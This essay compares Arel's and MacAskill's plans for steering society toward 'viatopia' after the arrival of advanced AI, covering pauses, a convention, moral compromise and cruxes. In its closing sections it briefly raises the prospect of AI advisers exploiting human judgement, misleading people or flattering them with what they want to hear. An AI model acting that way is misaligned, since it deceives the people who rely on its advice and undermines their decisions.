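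MacAskill accepted the objection for worlds that do well because people converge on the right values, but rejected it for worlds that do well only because the correct moral theory is easygoing. Suppose that under one theory, value reaches its limit with a single flourishing planet, while under another it keeps growing with every galaxy. Reaching 100% on the first may matter less than reaching 1% on the second, so we can't simply compare the percentages.

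He also proposed improving many factors together, and Moorhouse followed up by pointing to the effect of correlation. With five independent factors, the expected product is 1/32. If all five rise and fall together, it is 1/6, although no single factor is better on average. The effect is far larger in the illustration with 100 considerations. If there is a 10% chance that all the errors happen together, and otherwise none do, expected value rises from 0.6% to 90%. The degree of independence between errors can therefore matter more than the number of considerations.

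Arel answered in October that better reasoning can turn a fragile world into a more robust one. He hopes that automated strategy research will let people handle many considerations at once and find broad interventions that keep improving society's position. In the illustration, such research would have to cut the chance of error on each of 100 independent considerations from 10% to about 1.4% for society to reach half the error-free value. That target is demanding, but shared research might also make the errors more correlated, which would raise expected value even if the error rate stayed the same.

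MacAskill notes that the same reasoning can favour putting one decision-maker in charge of everything. He calls this an argument against his own preference for spreading power, and says it needs careful handling because centralised power has a terrible record. Arel's version carries a similar risk, since a hidden flaw in research that everyone relied on could spoil every decision at once.

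## How would each of them get society to viatopia?

MacAskill would begin with a pause short enough for governments to accept, which they could extend as they learned more. Arel would begin earlier, by preparing designs for viatopia and winning support for them before anyone has to choose. The two plans are mostly compatible, but they differ over who should reflect and what should happen if people never agree.

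### Bootstrapping from a one-month pause

MacAskill thinks people could work toward viatopia by using one period of reflection to secure a longer one, then repeating the process. This is a hopeful version of a danger he calls "lock-in escape velocity". In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on indefinitely. They don't need a way to rule forever at any stage.

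In his first example, the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month at the start of the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement. At the end of the month, its decision-makers may decide they need another, and later a few more. The country could plausibly pause alone for the first month without losing its lead. It would also make each decision with more recent information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

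MacAskill's second example is a constitutional convention. Once human-level AI exists and reliably does what people intend, the leading country invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. He says the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insist on doing all the reflection themselves.

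Longer extensions make a pause much more likely to last, because it needs fewer approvals. Suppose, for illustration, that decision-makers approve each extension with a probability of 90%. A pause that they renew one month at a time has a 31% chance of lasting a year. If the first period is one month and each later period is twice as long as the one before, the pause reaches 15 months after three extensions, and has a 73% chance of getting there.

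But a commenter on the forum copy, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, pointed out that ever longer constitutional settlements could themselves gradually lead to lock-in, the original danger. The commenter also noted a gap in the analogy, since the leaders in the first story keep choosing extensions because they want power throughout, but people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue. Another reader worried that supporters of fast AI development would see a one-month pause as a slippery slope if its advocates openly hoped to extend it.

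### The intelligence explosion convention

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: The Intelligence Explosion Convention*, gives a more detailed plan. Forethought had published it on 26 January, nine days before he posted it on the forum. He calls it work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue. It keeps the one-month pause and the option of extending it, but changes much of the rest:

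| | Bootstrapping post | January 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Aligned human-level AI exists | Experts, guided by benchmarks, judge that the explosion is beginning |
| Who attends | All countries | Countries that verifiably pause and avoid aggression such as stealing AI models |
| Who has the final say | Not specified | Probably the US |
| What they write | A constitution, perhaps temporary | A series of treaties |

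The US would commit to the pause in advance. MacAskill wants it to start before any country can dominate the others, but late enough that politicians take the explosion seriously and AI can help them deliberate. The treaties would cover AI, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

MacAskill argues that a country in the lead would have reasons to pause rather than keep going, because a pause would reduce the risk of theft or a pre-emptive attack and its political leaders would themselves be uneasy about such rapid change. He concedes that the plan might fail if the country is only a few months ahead. A short lead is a problem for bootstrapping too, because no country can keep extending a pause alone for longer than its lead lasts. Later extensions would depend on rivals also pausing, and the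 offer of a seat at the convention gives them some reason to do so.

### Arel's diversity mechanism

A month is very little time to design a society from nothing, but Arel's diversity mechanism would give the delegates plans to work from. He expects that if only one or two plans are ready when people gain the power to shape the future, they may carry one out without considering others. If they have dozens of attractive plans, they will have an obvious reason to stop and compare them. One of his proposals for producing these plans is the Good World Project, in which an AI would interview people about the future they want and write up each person's vision.

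Arel's corrected essay no longer treats this as the core of MacAskill's bootstrapping, but its main account still doesn't match MacAskill's post. Arel says the core insight is that research on viatopia reveals crucial considerations, which justify more delay and so more research. MacAskill argues that a small pause is politically feasible and gives people time to decide whether they need a longer one. He doesn't mention research on viatopia. Arel also leaves out MacAskill's first example, a one-month AI pause.

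Arel's reading has some basis, since MacAskill says that a little reflection might show decision-makers that they need much more. Later in the corrected essay, Arel describes bootstrapping as using temporary commitments that people can extend as conditions change, which is much closer to the original.

The diversity mechanism seems more useful for improving a pause than for causing one. A government that fears losing a race won't necessarily stop because it has twelve good plans, and each faction could pick its favourite. MacAskill instead expects that if governments schedule a convention, think tanks will have a reason to prepare proposals for it.

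### Two kinds of compromise

Arel expects abundance to settle many conflicts because most people are content once they have enough. Under his existential compromise, people who want a modest utopia could keep it forever. In his June 2025 draft, they could have almost any utopia they chose on Earth. In return, nobody could leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until deep reflection was complete and humanity could make an informed collective decision about the rest of the universe.

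In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar bargain. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. For such trades to produce a near-best future, some people with power must hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, though they could be a small minority. The bargaining can still fail in several ways:

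- Rival views may both want as many resources as possible. If two groups would each fill every galaxy with a different kind of bliss, an even split gives each about half of what it wants, and trade can add little.
- Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care pay up. On moral views that give extra weight to bad things, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.
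- If very few people hold power, the correct view may have nobody to bargain for it.
- A majority may ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly.

Arel's compromise works well for people who are easily satisfied, but it postpones the conflict between groups that want everything. That resolves the conflict only if reflection leads those groups to agree, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. An objective moral truth, if there is one, may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it. Without one, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to agree. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best. Arel's ban might therefore lead to the same conflict between better-informed groups.

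MacAskill also wants to delay settling space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that new laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He also recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, for example after 20 years. Arel's ban has no expiry date, and he says that an ongoing process of reflection might be better than one that finishes. If reflection never finishes, it is hard to see when the ban would end. Under MacAskill's approach, a restriction could lapse before people were ready.

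### Whom to persuade and what to build

In his essay on buy-in, Arel treats AI companies as likely allies. He says most of their leaders have signed the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for widely shared benefits from AI. He thinks competition may be pushing them away from the public good, so they could return to it once they have built aligned AI. He focuses on the US government and hopes AI will help policymakers understand long-term questions and find treaties that many countries can accept. He would first offer security and abundance to the public, because he expects people to care more about the far future once their own needs are met. He admits this picture is a toy model.

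MacAskill worries more about what companies and governments might do with their power. He wants AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. He also wants democratic allies of the US to increase their share of the chip supply chain so that they keep some bargaining power. This seems the safer starting point, because Arel expects the company that wins the race to turn back to the public good just when it would have the least need to compromise. Arel does say that society must be secure against power grabs before viatopia begins, and MacAskill's measures would help achieve that.

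Their lists of projects overlap less than one might expect, because Arel deliberately concentrates on work that helps other work, and refers readers to MacAskill for direct interventions. His main proposals are:

- *A research incubator.* Researchers would generate 200 to 300 ideas, narrow them to about five for detailed study, and write launch plans for two to four. A 16-week fellowship would train more people to do this. In August 2026 Arel was still collecting names for a fellowship that wasn't ready.
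- *Crux.* This is a forum, developed by Dony Christie, for sharing crucial considerations. Arel announced a soft launch in *If researchers shared their #1 idea daily, we'd navigate existential challenges* (2026), with a limit of one post a day and 1,111 words a post. In the October design, a user's ratings count for more if they predict the community's eventual ratings.
- *Automated strategy research.* AI would carry out many small steps of reasoning, check them for errors, and simulate how different interventions might interact.
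- *Human-AI symbiosis.* AI tools would help people to become wiser, happier and more capable as AI itself improves.

MacAskill also wants to use AI to improve human decisions, which is close to the last two. Both lists are early sketches, and MacAskill expects many of his own ideas to turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

### Primary cruxes and societal primary goods

To choose between the many possible projects, Arel separates primary cruxes from secondary ones. In *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically* (2026), he defines primary cruxes as factors that, if we get them all right, are enough to get everything else right, so we could ignore the secondary cruxes for now and still solve them later. At the highest level, the only two primary cruxes he names are preventing existential catastrophes and achieving deep reflection.

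Arel's primary cruxes and MacAskill's societal primary goods are both intermediate conditions for a society to secure first, leaving many questions for later. But MacAskill claims only that his goods would help a society whatever its aims. A rich, peaceful and technologically advanced society could have all of them and never ask what its future should be. Arel makes the much stronger claim that the primary cruxes are sufficient.

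At the top level, the claim is true almost by definition, since a society that had achieved deep reflection would already know what to do and would probably do it. Finding more specific conditions that lead to such a society is harder, and Arel acknowledges that his categories get "mushy" at that level. One reader doubted that the distinction made the problem any easier and asked for an example.

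### How fast, and who decides?

MacAskill doesn't specify how long reflection should last, since AI might make it short. Arel worries about decisions made hastily and without enough wisdom. He suggests that humans might keep the main role in determining values for a long time, in societies not radically different from ours, at least until they are confident about giving AI significant influence.

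Arel and MacAskill differ less than they first appear to. Arel wants AI to do much of the strategic research, and he accepts that some designs for viatopia might move quickly. MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion, partly by keeping human decisions essential to AI research. They differ mainly over moral reflection. Arel leans towards having humans lead it for a long time, while MacAskill has no fixed view.

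MacAskill's work gives Arel some support here. If AI advisers thought a thousand times faster than people, they could do about 83 years of thinking during a one-month convention, but the delegates would still have only a month to absorb the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of reflection may not persuade them in a short conversation. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. With fast AI reflection, people could therefore have to choose between obeying advice they don't understand and ignoring it.

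### Could an agreement entrench a dictator?

On 29 August 2026 Arel published a short post about "Plan A". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the plan as a positive vision from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Arel fears an enforceable deal in which the US and China develop advanced AI together and each may do whatever it wants with its share of the universe. A dictator could then have power over as many as 10^52 future people, which Arel finds frightening even if their lives were good on balance. He has no alternative plan and asks readers for one.

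Arel's worry doesn't apply to the pause in MacAskill's convention, but it could apply to the treaties. MacAskill would like key countries, including China, to attend. Space resources are on the agenda, and he wants ways to enforce the agreements. He has also suggested that the US could promise to protect Chinese sovereignty in return for China's consent to American leadership in AI. If delegates made such a promise permanent and extended it to other star systems, they would create a situation much like the one Arel describes.

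MacAskill's preference for temporary commitments would help, though a ruler with 20 secure years might use them to secure the next 40. MacAskill lists preventing autocracy first among the ways to keep options open, so he would presumably oppose a treaty like this. But his outline of the convention contains no rule against one. Arel's existential compromise needs a similar safeguard, because "any utopia people choose" protects them only if each person can choose and leave, and no government can choose for them.

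### Wei Dai's objection

Both plans face Wei Dai's objection that people disagree about what good reflection is. MacAskill wrote up bootstrapping so that he could mention it in a reply to Wei Dai, and it partly answers the objection, because people who disagree about how to reflect can still pause if they agree that they aren't ready to decide. Wei Dai has made a similar point, that a little extra progress could be enormously valuable if it enabled humanity to make good decisions about when to pause AI.

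Ending the pause is harder, because someone must judge that the reflection has gone well enough. MacAskill expects AI advice to help with these decisions. Wei Dai replies that people can currently check progress on such questions only with human judgement, and that it may be easier for AI to exploit that judgement than to make real progress. He also thinks people often adopt moral views to gain status, which more time and better arguments might not change.

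Arel's plan is more vulnerable than MacAskill's because people would have to recognise when comprehensive reflection was complete before lifting his ban on expansion. Crux wouldn't settle whether reflection was complete, since it gives more influence to users who predict what the community will come to believe, whether or not the community is right. Arel's suggestion of running several viatopias in parallel is a better answer, because communities could reflect in their own ways without first agreeing on a method. They might still disagree about which of them had reflected well.

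Moral trade gives MacAskill another fallback, because people can bargain without agreeing about values or how to reflect on them. But it still requires that somebody with power has reflected well. If AI advisers mislead everyone, or people choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear, perhaps none of the people bargaining will want what is best.
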